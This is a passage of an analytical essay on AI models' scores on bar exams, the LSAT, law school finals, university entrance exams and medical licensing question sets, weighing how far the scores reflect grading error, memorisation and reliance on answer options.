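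GPT-4 still scored 85 exam points higher than GPT-3.5. The same calculation puts GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test takers, so OpenAI had overstated that model's percentile too. The rise from the 2nd to the 62nd percentile is smaller than the 80 percentile points OpenAI announced, but Martínez called it impressive, arguably no less so than the official version.

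Differences between scores above the pass mark on a bar exam are also less informative than differences between scores on an admission test. Law schools reward a higher LSAT score, but a candidate who expects to pass the bar comfortably has little reason to study for another 30 points.

### How secure the score is

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part of the test 50 times, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. Its score varied with the prompt, from 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question to 79.5% with worked examples and detailed instructions. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates.

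The essay marks are less reliable, and Martínez identified three problems with them. Katz and colleagues relied on published good answers, whose scores are not known outside the state bars, instead of the detailed marking guides that official graders have for each question. The two researchers who marked the essays do not report having the training in marking this exam that official graders have. They also knew they were marking a model, whereas official graders practise on a set of 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, until they agree on what each mark means. The researchers asked other lawyers to check some answers blind, and they gave the same marks or higher ones, but apparently without an official marking guide either.

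A small error in GPT-4's score on the written half of the exam could change its percentile considerably. A score nine points lower would drop it from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers.

Only a much larger error would change the pass to a fail. GPT-4 scored 158 points on multiple choice, so it needed 112 from the written half to reach 270. On the direct conversion the researchers used, that is an average mark of about 3.4 out of 6. They gave it an average of 4.2, so to turn a fail into a pass they would have had to overmark its answers by about 0.8 points on average.

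The format of the questions may have helped too. Barros, Moore and Barros-King (2025), in *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, argue that bar questions are heavily prompted, meaning they contain words that direct the model to the relevant law. For example, a question that mentions a motion to dismiss for lack of personal jurisdiction already identifies the legal issue. Katz and colleagues probably added to this effect by splitting the essays into separate sub-questions. In tests from August 2024, GPT-4 did fairly well on bar questions but poorly on a property-law final that left it to find the issues itself. Clients rarely name the legal issue for their lawyers, which limits what GPT-4's pass showed about its ability to do legal work. Early tests of GPT-5 in August 2025 found it much better at questions that require finding the issues.

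### Bar questions in 2025 and 2026

The most recent scores on US bar questions come from Descrybe (2026), a company that sells legal software. In March 2026, it tested its own product and three general models on what appears to be the same 200-question practice exam that Katz and colleagues used. The models had no web access. Descrybe's product scored 100%, ChatGPT 5.2 93.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 92.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%.

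That perfect score and the small differences between the other systems deserve little weight. ChatGPT beat Gemini by only three of the 200 questions, and the standard error of a score of 93.5% on a test that size is 1.7 points. The general models' scores are still somewhat useful because Descrybe had no commercial reason to inflate them. If they are roughly right, the best general model's error rate fell from 24% to 6.5% in three years. Some of that drop could be due to memorization, since the practice exam has been on sale since 2021 and Descrybe concedes that any of the systems may have seen it in training.

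The remaining mistakes would be hard for a user to notice. Descrybe found that 49 of the three models' 52 wrong answers came with confident, well-organised reasoning. All three models erred together on only one question, so comparing their answers would have revealed most errors, though the user would still have needed to work out which model was right.

Independent evidence on written answers comes from Greece. *GreekBarBench* (2025) tested 13 models on free-text questions from the Greek bar exams and scored them automatically. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.4 and GPT-4.1 8.3, where 6 is a pass, and only the two smallest models failed. All the models did worst at citing the right articles of law. Automatic scoring cannot replace official grading, but the best scores were far enough above 6 that they would still be passes after correcting for modest errors. In Japan, a specially trained model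 reached the official pass mark on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, according to *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026). That paper left the essays for later work.

### A perfect LSAT

The LSAT tests whether applicants can analyse arguments and understand difficult passages. It requires no knowledge of law and is scored from 120 to 180. *From LSAT* (2021) described a system built for the test that scored 151, about the same as the median candidate. The system got 69.1% on reading comprehension and 63.5% on logical reasoning, but only 30.9% on analytical reasoning, a section of logic puzzles. GPT-3.5 scored 149 and GPT-4 scored 163, neither with any special training for the exam. OpenAI found that 39% of its LSAT questions overlapped with GPT-4's training data, but the reported score already allows for this.

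*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the first documented case of a language model answering every question correctly on an officially released LSAT. The test, from April 2025, had 50 logical reasoning and 27 reading comprehension questions but no logic puzzles, so it differed somewhat from the exam the 2021 system took. Ku gave eight reasoning models one question at a time, with a simple request for the answer.

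Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got all 77 questions right. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each missed one, which still converts to the maximum score of 180. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed three.

Getting all 77 questions right took some luck. Kimi K2 Thinking missed one question under a second prompt and three under another, while DeepSeek-R1 got all 77 right under both of those prompts. On a larger set of 1,037 questions from older LSATs, Kimi scored 97.2%. If the questions were independent and equally hard, a model with a 97.2% chance on each would get 77 in a row right about one time in nine (0.972⁷⁷ ≈ 0.11). Ku tried several models and prompts, so at least one perfect score was fairly likely. The five strongest models all scored between 97% and 99% on the larger set, which is more informative than a perfect score on 77 questions.

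Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. All eight models have stated training cut-off dates before the April 2025 test came out. The older questions could have been in their training data, but the strongest models did about equally well on both sets. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on the new test and 98.8% on the old questions.

Ku goes too far in stating that even the strongest human performers fall short of 180 on the LSAT, since one of the paper's contributors, who reviewed the explanations for a side experiment, had scored 180. The median among students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. The best models are therefore level with the best human candidates on this exam and well above most applicants to elite law schools.

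### What the reasoning phase adds

Ku also tested how much the models' long reasoning before each answer contributes to their performance. Users could turn this reasoning off only in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

| Model | April 2025 test, reasoning on | April 2025 test, reasoning off | Older questions, reasoning on | Older questions, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 93.5% | 98.8% | 95.5% |
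| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 90.9% | 97.9% | 95.4% |

On the April 2025 test, the drops of 5.2 and 7.8 points amount to only four and six questions, and GPT-5's could be due to chance. On the older questions, which give a better estimate, each model dropped by about three points, which is smaller but clearly not due to chance. Claude Opus 4 lost almost nothing on reading comprehension but fell from 97.9% to 94.0% on logical reasoning.

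Ku concludes that a perfect score requires a model that reasons, not just a larger one. That is plausible for the last few questions, but most of the rise since 2023 remains with the reasoning phase off. GPT-4 missed 28% of its LSAT questions, while GPT-5 missed 4.5% of the older questions without reasoning and 1.2% with it. The reasoning phase added only 3.3 percentage points, but it removed almost three-quarters of the remaining errors. This comparison may still understate the value of reasoning, since training a model to reason at length could also improve the answers it gives with the reasoning phase off.

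Long reasoning is not enough for a high score. Ku tested two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They wrote in the same style as R1 but scored only 55.8% and 53.2% on the April 2025 test. One question asked what an argument about early paper money in Massachusetts had to assume. The argument relied on a law that required playing cards to be used as currency, so it had to assume that the cards were made of paper. R1 identified this assumption, but the smaller imitator did not and chose a different option.

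## New examinations marked by human examiners

The LSAT results make memorisation an unlikely explanation for high scores, but only on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's bar essay scores had another weakness, because the researchers who marked the essays knew that a model had written them and had no official marking guide. Some law professors have avoided many of these problems by giving models the final exams they had just written for their own students and grading the answers by the same standard as the class's. These tests are small, but the grades are easy to interpret because they can be compared with those of a known class that took the same exam.

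### Why a new paper and a regular examiner help

A model cannot have memorised the answers to an examination written after it was trained. Its training data may still include similar questions, but students also practise on old papers.

The regular examiner also supplies the human comparison. On a class curve, an A+ puts a model level with the best few students. An early example is from the University of Minnesota. Choi, Hickman and colleagues, in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (2023), had ChatGPT answer 95 multiple-choice and 12 essay questions from four real exams, then graded its answers blind as part of their normal marking. It averaged a C+. That was a pass, but the students averaged a B+, and ChatGPT was at or near the bottom of the class, according to the ABA Journal's *Can a chatbot earn a JD?*

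Many recent legal benchmarks use another language model as the marker, which is much cheaper. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a test based on the Polish exam for the public-procurement appeals board. The model marker had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave three judgments written by models 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Automatic marking did better on four US law school finals. GPT-5's marks closely tracked the professors' grades when it had their marking guides, though a marker that ranks most answers correctly can still miss an error that should fail one of them.

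Human markers are also inconsistent. In a 1968 experiment that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a marking guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 means complete agreement between markers, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. This fits the standard formula for averaging *k* markers, *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one marker. By the same formula, adding just a second marker would raise reliability from 0.58 to about 0.73. In a German experiment, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 exam scripts, and the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

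Some of this error could favour models. Nagl also cites evidence that grades rise with an answer's length and use of legal jargon, and language models produce both easily. Hiding the writer's identity from examiners does not remove that advantage.

### The Maryland finals

Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have repeated the experiment with successive OpenAI models. *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)*, on TaxProf Blog, reproduces their summary of the spring 2025 round. The reasoning model o3, set to high effort, got three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B on the same curve as the students. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo's answers would have received grades from B+ to D.

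The professors explained two of o3's lowest grades, and the American Arbitration Association's *ChatGPT Gets an A+* identifies the courses. The B was in administrative law. In 2024 the US Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, a decision that required courts to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The 2024 ruling was not in o3's training data, so the model relied on law that no longer applied. One of the B+s was in secured transactions, the law of loans backed by property, where the professors had failed to give o3 a key part of the exam instructions.

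The missing instructions were a mistake in the test, so it is reasonable to disregard that grade. But outdated knowledge is a real weakness in a model that answers from memory, even though web search or a copy of the new ruling could fix it. A client would not excuse a lawyer for the same error. Old public questions would not reveal this weakness, because their answer keys may be as out of date as the model.

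In a side experiment on the torts exam (torts is the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), the professors gave o3 their colleague's full class notes, about 70,000 words. It did slightly worse than without them. One exam isn't enough to tell whether the notes caused the drop, but o3 didn't need them to get a good grade.

The 2025 marking was not fully blind, so the professors' expectations could have raised or lowered the grades. For a later round, they planned to have the registrar paste a model's answers into the normal exam software. The model would be told to make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes. The professors could then grade the answers without knowing which were the model's, and test whether they could pick them out.

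### Whether the grades have reached a plateau

In spring 2026 the professors tested GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, at a new "xhigh" effort setting. They concluded that it did not noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists GPT-5.5's grades as two A+s, three As, two As and a B+. The two As listed separately were probably A−s that lost their minus signs.

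On that reading, and with the common scale on which an A+ counts 4.33, an A 4, an A− 3.67, a B+ 3.33 and a B 3, the averages are:

- o3: (3 × 4.33 + 4 + 3.67 + 2 × 3.33 + 3)/8 = 3.79
- GPT-5.5: (2 × 4.33 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 3.67 + 3.33)/8 = 3.92

GPT-5.5 therefore did slightly better on the plain average. If the blog's list is correct as printed, GPT-5.5 averaged 4.00 and the gain was larger. The professors' more negative view depends partly on excluding the two grades they had explained, which raises o3's average to 4.00.

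| Measure | o3, spring 2025 | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight grades | 3.79 | 3.92 |
| The same, with an A+ counted as 4.0 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Average without o3's two explained grades | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| The same, with an A+ counted as 4.0 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Number of A+s | 3 | 2 |
| Number of grades of A or better | 4 | 5 |
| Lowest grade | B | B+ |

Removing two bad grades only from o3's average favors o3. If both rounds covered the same courses, a fairer comparison would drop administrative law and secured transactions for both models. GPT-5.5's average on the other six exams would be 3.78 if its two best grades were in those courses and 4.06 if its two worst were, so it could be below or above o3's 4.00.

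Eight exams are also too few to settle the question. If the grades are treated as independent samples, the difference of 0.12 between the plain averages has a standard error of about 0.22, so the results are compatible with anything from a decline of about 0.3 grade points to a gain of more than half a point. An unreliable marker adds to the scatter, and the exams and students differ from year to year.

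The grading scale might also hide some progress. Where o3 already had an A+, a better model could not improve on it. This can't be the whole explanation, because six of GPT-5.5's grades were below A+. But moving from an A− to an A+ is harder than moving from a D to a B, because it means overtaking the best students in the class rather than catching up with the middle.

The professors called the plateau "apparent", said it might be noise in a small sample, and allowed that new technology could restart the rise. They also thought the plateau fitted a pattern on other legal benchmarks. Their data are good evidence that models improved greatly between GPT-4-turbo and o3, but provide very little evidence about the year after that.

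### Professors as the comparison group

A study led by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko compared models with professors, a more demanding comparison group than students. *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that 16 contracts professors from 14 US law schools wrote questions of the kind students bring to office hours. The researchers chose 40, and the professors wrote short answers to some of them. The professors then chose between two answers 2,918 times, without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written each one.

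The models won about 75% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all but one of the professors, and its difference from that professor was not statistically significant. NotebookLM, a Google system that could consult the course's casebook, did about as well (74.8%, against 75.9% for Gemini), so access to the book seems to have added little. Stanford University (2026) emphasised that the professors flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. But the rate for individual professors' answers ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so the most careful professors did better than either model.

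This is strong evidence about short explanations of contract law, but weaker evidence about exams, in which a candidate has to find the issues in a long set of facts and argue them. Comparing answers in pairs does seem to rank them reliably. In another experiment that Nagl describes, attorneys almost perfectly recovered the intended order of answers written at three levels of quality when they compared pairs, but barely did so when they scored answers against a marking guide. But a preference can't establish that an answer would pass, because the better of two answers may still be bad.

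### Essays from the Japanese bar exam

Law faculty in Japan gave models far lower marks. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, used 21 essay questions, one per year from 2021 to 2023 in each of seven compulsory subjects. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus each answered every question under three conditions: given the question alone, given sample questions and answers from other years as well, and given those samples plus the relevant articles of law. Seven experts, one for each subject, marked the 189 answers.

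The average score was 25.6 out of 100. In the real exam, a score below 25 is an automatic failure, and a score from 42 to 57 counts as adequate. 27 answers (14%) were adequate or better, and none was excellent.

| Model | Question alone | With sample answers | With samples and articles of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |

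o3 earned three A+s in Maryland but averaged about 30 in Japan. Several things could explain the difference. The Japanese exam requires long answers based on Japanese statutes and precedents, which are probably scarcer in the training data than US law. The researchers also ran o3 at medium effort, not high. Finally, each subject had only one marker, whose severity could have affected the results. Civil law marks were especially low, with o3 averaging 10.7 on the question alone, compared with 51.3 in constitutional law, but without a second marker, we can't tell whether o3 was worse at civil law or had a harsher examiner.

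The experts' comments suggest weaknesses in both writing style and legal analysis. Experts criticised writing in fragments and bullet points in 28% of the commented answers produced without sample answers, and providing samples mostly fixed this. Samples helped much less with applying law to the facts of a case, which experts criticised in about 30% of commented answers under every condition.

A law graduate also checked every reference to a law or precedent and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 references to laws were false, as were 66.9% of the 441 references to precedents. The reasoning model, o3, did worst. Given only the question, it made 681 references in its 21 answers, and 34.7% of them were false, while GPT-4o made 103, of which 11.7% were false. Supplying the articles of law reduced o3's error rate to 22.8%.

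The questions were already public when the researchers tested the models, so they could have been in the models' training data. That would normally inflate scores, which makes the poor results more striking. But the newest model tested was from April 2025, so the study can't show how 2026 models would do. The researchers also warn against direct comparison with real candidates, because they could not fully reproduce the official marking.

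Models had trouble with the multiple-choice part of the exam as well. In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, GPT-4.1 without special training averaged 67 points out of 175 on the 2024 paper, where the pass mark was 93. After training on the previous five years' papers, and with a second step to check its answers, it averaged 94.7. Many questions required it to judge several statements together, and it still answered only 49% correctly. The narrow pass came from partial credit and a low pass mark, so it is weak evidence of mastery.

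### The University of Tokyo's entrance exam

The clearest yearly rise on new exam papers comes from the entrance exam that the Todai project gave up on in 2016. The exam admits undergraduates, so a high score does not show graduate-level or professional ability. The Japanese AI company LifePrompt has given OpenAI's models the exam each year, and teachers from the cram school Kawaijuku have marked the written answers. According to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*, ChatGPT failed in 2024, o1 passed in 2025, and ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking beat the top human candidates in 2026.

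In 2026 ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam, while the best candidate for Natural Sciences III, the highly competitive medical track, scored 453. On the humanities exam it scored 452, and the best human score was 434. The top human score varies from year to year, but 503 is also well above the highest medical-track score in 2025, which was 473 according to the University of Tokyo's table of admission results. The average among those admitted to the track that year was 395. The national multiple-choice test accounts for only 110 of the 550 points and the university's own papers for the other 440, so ChatGPT must have done very well on the university's papers to reach 503.

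Mathematics scores improved most. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's score on the science mathematics paper rose from 38 to 120 out of 120 in one year. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, the teachers marked it down in 2025 for mistakes and gaps in its written explanations, but a year later found its answers much closer to model solutions. Their comments imply that they knew they were marking an AI's work.

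ChatGPT did much worse in world history, scoring only 25%. The teachers marked it down because they thought it had the knowledge but connected it poorly, and it also lost points on the exam for answers over the length limit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the same subject, so not all frontier models did this badly. ChatGPT still outscored every human on the humanities exam as a whole, so a candidate's total can hide a very low score in one subject.

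## Medical licensing questions

Grades on new law finals are easy to interpret, but each round of testing covers only a few exams. The main medical question sets contain thousands of questions with fixed answers, so luck and inconsistent marking matter little. Their scores are harder to interpret because the questions are multiple-choice and have been public for years. On the best-known set, the top score rose from 37% in 2020 to 97% in October 2026. How much medical knowledge this represents depends on how far models rely on the answer options and on memory. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested both in *From Small to Large*.

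### The licensing exam and MedQA

Most doctors in the US have to pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before they can practise. It has three parts, called Steps, which they take during medical school and their first years of training. A typical question describes a patient in a long paragraph, then asks for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next test to order.

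*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. It has 12,723 English questions, collected from real and practice papers that were freely available online, with 1,273 reserved for testing. Of 100 questions the researchers checked, 98 described a patient's case. One is about a 57-year-old man with weakness in his right arm and leg. To answer it, a candidate has to recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerves that control movement, and know that mutations in the gene SOD1 can cause it.

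MedQA differs from the real exam in two ways. It mixes questions from all three Steps, which candidates pass separately. Jin and colleagues also deleted one wrong option from each question for copyright reasons, leaving four and making guessing easier. Someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 60% on average with five options and 62.5% with four.

*Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) compares models with a pass mark of 60% and an expert score of 87%, and other researchers have reused both figures. If the pass mark comes from an exam with five options per question, it is slightly too lenient for MedQA. The expert score is less certain. Jin and colleagues gave no human baseline because candidates' results vary so much, from almost full marks to failing. The 87% matches the 95th-percentile score behind MMLU's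 expert estimate. If it has the same origin, it describes a very strong candidate on the real exam rather than practising specialists answering MedQA's questions.

### From 37% to 97%

| Date | Model | Best MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | BioBERT-Large, with passages from textbooks | 36.7% |
| 2022 | PubMedGPT | 50.3% |
| December 2022 | Codex | 60.2% |
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6% |
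| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1% |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9% |

The score rose by 60 points in six years, with 36 of those points gained in about a year, between PubMedGPT and Med-PaLM 2. *MedConsultBench* (2026) reports that Google's Med-Gemini later scored 91.1%. The last two rows of the table are for different models, so the difference between their scores does not measure a month's progress.

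Models first reached the pass mark in late 2022. Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code, passed by 0.2 points, far less than the standard error of 1.4 points. Liévin and colleagues showed it five worked examples, sampled 100 answers to each question and took the most common one. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) reports that Google's Flan-PaLM passed by a wider margin in the same month.

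Earlier in 2022, models had fallen short in both knowledge and reasoning. A doctor on Liévin's team read 50 explanations that InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, had written for MedQA questions. Of the 34 that led to wrong answers, 29 contained a reasoning error, 25 showed wrong or insufficient knowledge, and 17 showed that the model had misread the question.

Better general models seem to have mattered more than medical training. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) attributes Med-PaLM 2's score to a stronger base model, extra training on medical material and a method for combining several answers. But GPT-4, a general model, got only about five fewer questions right.

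Since May 2023 the best score has risen by ten points, which cut the share of wrong answers from 13.5% to 3.1%. Small models have also caught up with the large models of 2023. In September 2026, Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, scored 91.9%.

The 96.9% comes from *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6.1 Sol answered each question once, at low reasoning effort and without web access, tools or images. More effort made no clear difference for the three other models that the researchers tested at two effort settings. One lost 0.9 points, and the others gained 1.0 and 1.3. Leaving out the 108 questions that they flagged because they might depend on a missing image barely changed GPT-6.1 Sol's score. The researchers did not measure whether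 any model had seen MedQA in training.

### Two question sets that rose more slowly

Researchers often report MedQA results alongside those from two other question sets. *MedMCQA* (2022) introduced 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, covering 21 subjects. These questions average about 13 words, compared with 117 in MedQA, and mostly test single facts. Each PubMedQA item pairs the summary of a published study with a stated conclusion, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the summary supports it.

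| | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best specially trained model, 2022 | 50.3% | 52.9% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 86.1% | 73.7% | 81.2% |
| Best of 14 models, September 2026 | 94.7% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| Pass mark | 60% | 50% | none |
| Expert baseline | 87% | 90% | 78% |

Scores on MedMCQA rose less than scores on MedQA in 2023 but have risen slightly more since. The best MedMCQA score is still six points below the expert baseline. PubMedQA scores have risen only 0.4 points since GPT-4, or two questions out of 500.

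The highest achievable score on PubMedQA is probably well below 100%. The baseline of 78% comes from a single human rater, and *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* suggested in 2022 that this might be close to the maximum. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday abilities, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The official answer is "yes", but all twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison answered "no".

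All twelve models missed the same 42 of the 500 PubMedQA questions (8.4%), 48 of 1,000 from MedMCQA (4.8%) and 12 of MedQA's 1,273 (0.9%). On most of these questions, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the official one. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the answer keys. It judged the official answer wrong, outdated or debatable on 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, a total that includes five from a fourth set. No doctor has confirmed those judgements, and models can share a mistake. Still, faulty questions probably limit MedQA scores less than PubMedQA scores. They can explain only part of the shortfall on MedMCQA, where models got 16% of questions wrong but fewer than 5% were missed by all twelve.

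### Taking away the answer options

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models on 3,076 questions. They chose a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, then added two models of known size because the developers of two of the larger ones had not disclosed theirs. The questions were MedQA's test set, 1,000 from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from MedBullets, a set of USMLE practice cases from 2022 onwards. Every model scored lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. MedBullets has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether its cases are harder for everyone or just less familiar to the models.

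The researchers then gave twelve of the models the same questions without the answer options. The models wrote their own answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each matched the official one. They excluded PubMedQA from this test because removing "yes", "no" and "maybe" does not make its questions open-ended. On the other 2,576 questions, the average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

| Question set | With options | Without options | Drop in points | Points that blind guessing would restore |
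|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 | 10.2 |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 | 14.8 |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 | 12.6 |
| All three | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 | 12.3 |

Every model did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop, from 89.8% to 65.9%. On MedQA alone, its score fell from 94.7% to 76.5%. The two MedGemma models, which Google had trained specially for medicine, had the largest drops, of 40.0 and 37.6 points.

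Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that much of a multiple-choice score measures skill at using the options. A model can eliminate implausible options, or recognise an answer it would not have produced itself. Their reading is reasonable, but other causes account for some of the drop.

### Other reasons for the drop

The simplest explanation is guessing. If a model can produce the answer to 50.9% of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest, it will score 50.9 + 49.1/4, or about 63%. Guessing alone could explain 12 of the 31 points, as the table's last column shows.

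Some questions also have no single correct answer without their options. One MedMCQA question begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which many statements could correctly complete. The MedQA question about ALS is about what is most likely associated with the cause of the patient's symptoms. The official answer is a mutation in SOD1, but a doctor who had not seen the options could give a different correct answer, and a judge comparing it with the key would reject it. Nobody has counted how many of the 2,576 questions have this problem.

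The judge seems to have applied the key accurately. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. An outside licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 other verdicts and agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. But 25 is a small sample. Even if 11% of all rejections were wrong, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that a sample of 25 contained no errors, and an error rate that high would account for another five or six points.

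The models may also have reasoned less. Dividing the study's token counts by the number of questions shows that MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with the options and 180 without them. These counts include the prompt, which may have been longer in the multiple-choice test, but 180 tokens for the question, instructions and answer leave little room for working through a case. Token use fell by a factor of about 9 to 11 for the two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B, which also had the largest drops in accuracy, and by a factor of less than 5 for every other model. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models depend more on the options, but shorter reasoning could explain the same result.

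The 50.9% score therefore probably understates what the models know, and the 82.3% score overstates what they can answer without the options. The pass mark and expert baseline apply only to the multiple-choice version, and there is no human score for the version without options. Doctors would also do worse without the options, so the experiment cannot show whether models depend on the options more than people do.

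### Whether the models remembered the questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal also reversed the task, showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. The judge then decided whether the generated question tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%.

The figure of a quarter may overstate memorization, because a model can often infer a question from its options. A doctor who saw "mutation in SOD1" beside "mutation in SMN1" could guess that the question was about a patient with a disease of the motor nerves. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 of the successful reconstructions. Both rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail that only memory could have supplied. This check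 is fairly weak, because the models that wrote the reconstructions had been told not to invent details about patients.

The models gave most of their correct answers on questions they could not reconstruct. Each model correctly answered 56% to 71% of all questions without being able to reconstruct them, and another 7% to 25% that it could reconstruct.

The models averaged 88.4% on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others. Even if familiarity caused this whole difference, it would have added little to their overall scores. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 89.6% overall and 88.0% on the questions it could not reconstruct, so familiarity added at most 1.6 points to its score by this measure. Much of the difference probably arises because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct. Among models given the same question, those that had reconstructed it were not clearly more likely to answer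 it correctly.

In a separate test for memorised wording, the researchers gave each model the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest, sometimes naming the question set and sometimes not. Naming the set should help a model that has memorised the text, but it barely changed the average overlap with the original. Of the 2,160 completions with the name, 10 were near-verbatim, as were 4 of the 2,160 without it.

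These results make it unlikely that word-for-word memory explains most of the scores. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of contamination. A model might remember which answer goes with a case without being able to reconstruct the case from four short options. Developers may also have trained models on MedQA's 10,178 public training questions, which closely resemble the test questions. That could raise scores in a way these experiments would not detect.

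### Spain's January 2026 exams

New exams are less likely to be contaminated. García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested models on the exams that Spain held in January 2026 for specialist training places. They used 839 questions across four professions, after removing cancelled ones. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort scored highest, at 94.8%. The models could still have seen the questions before the test, but these exams had been public for far less time than MedQA.

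| Exam | Questions | GPT-5.2, high effort | Average candidate | Faculty agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 99.5% | 65.3% | 97.0% |
| Nursing | 220 | 90.5% | 55.9% | 93.2% |
| Psychology | 210 | 92.4% | not given | 88.1% |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 97.1% | 61.3% | 93.7% |

GPT-5.2 missed only one question on the medical exam. Its lower scores on the other exams do not necessarily mean it knew less. In psychology, the faculty disagreed with the official key on almost 12% of the questions, which suggests that many answers were debatable. In nursing and pharmacy, the models averaged 71.2% on questions with images despite receiving only the text, so many of these questions must be answerable without the images.

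Scores on earlier Spanish exams show about the same rise as scores on MedQA. GPT-3.5 scored roughly 51% on the medical exam, according to research cited by García-Hidalgo and colleagues. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT* reports 86.8% for GPT-4 on the 2022 exam, excluding image questions. GPT-4 could barely use images then. It answered 13.0% of 23 image questions correctly in Spanish and 26.1% in English, about what guessing would give. On the 2026 medical exam, the models received the images and averaged 89.9% on the image questions.

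### Hard for people and hard for models

Average scores cannot show whether the questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. The rank correlation between question difficulty for models and for people was 0.40, compared with 0.63 in the simulation that treated models as very strong candidates.

A low correlation was partly inevitable, because all twelve set-ups were right on 81% of the questions and those questions cannot be ranked. The simulation allowed for this and gave models the same advantage over people on every question. The advantage is a fixed amount Δ on the log-odds scale (log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). If a share *h* of people answer a question correctly, a model's chance *m* is given by

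ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)) = ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)) + Δ

The researchers chose Δ so that the simulated models matched the real average score, then ran the simulation 2,000 times. None of the runs gave a correlation as low as 0.40.

To see how the real results differ, suppose Δ is 2.5. A model would then have a 98% chance of correctly answering a question that 80% of people get right, and a 79% chance on one that 24% of people get right. If twelve models answered the harder question independently, all of them would be right only about 6% of the time (0.79¹²).

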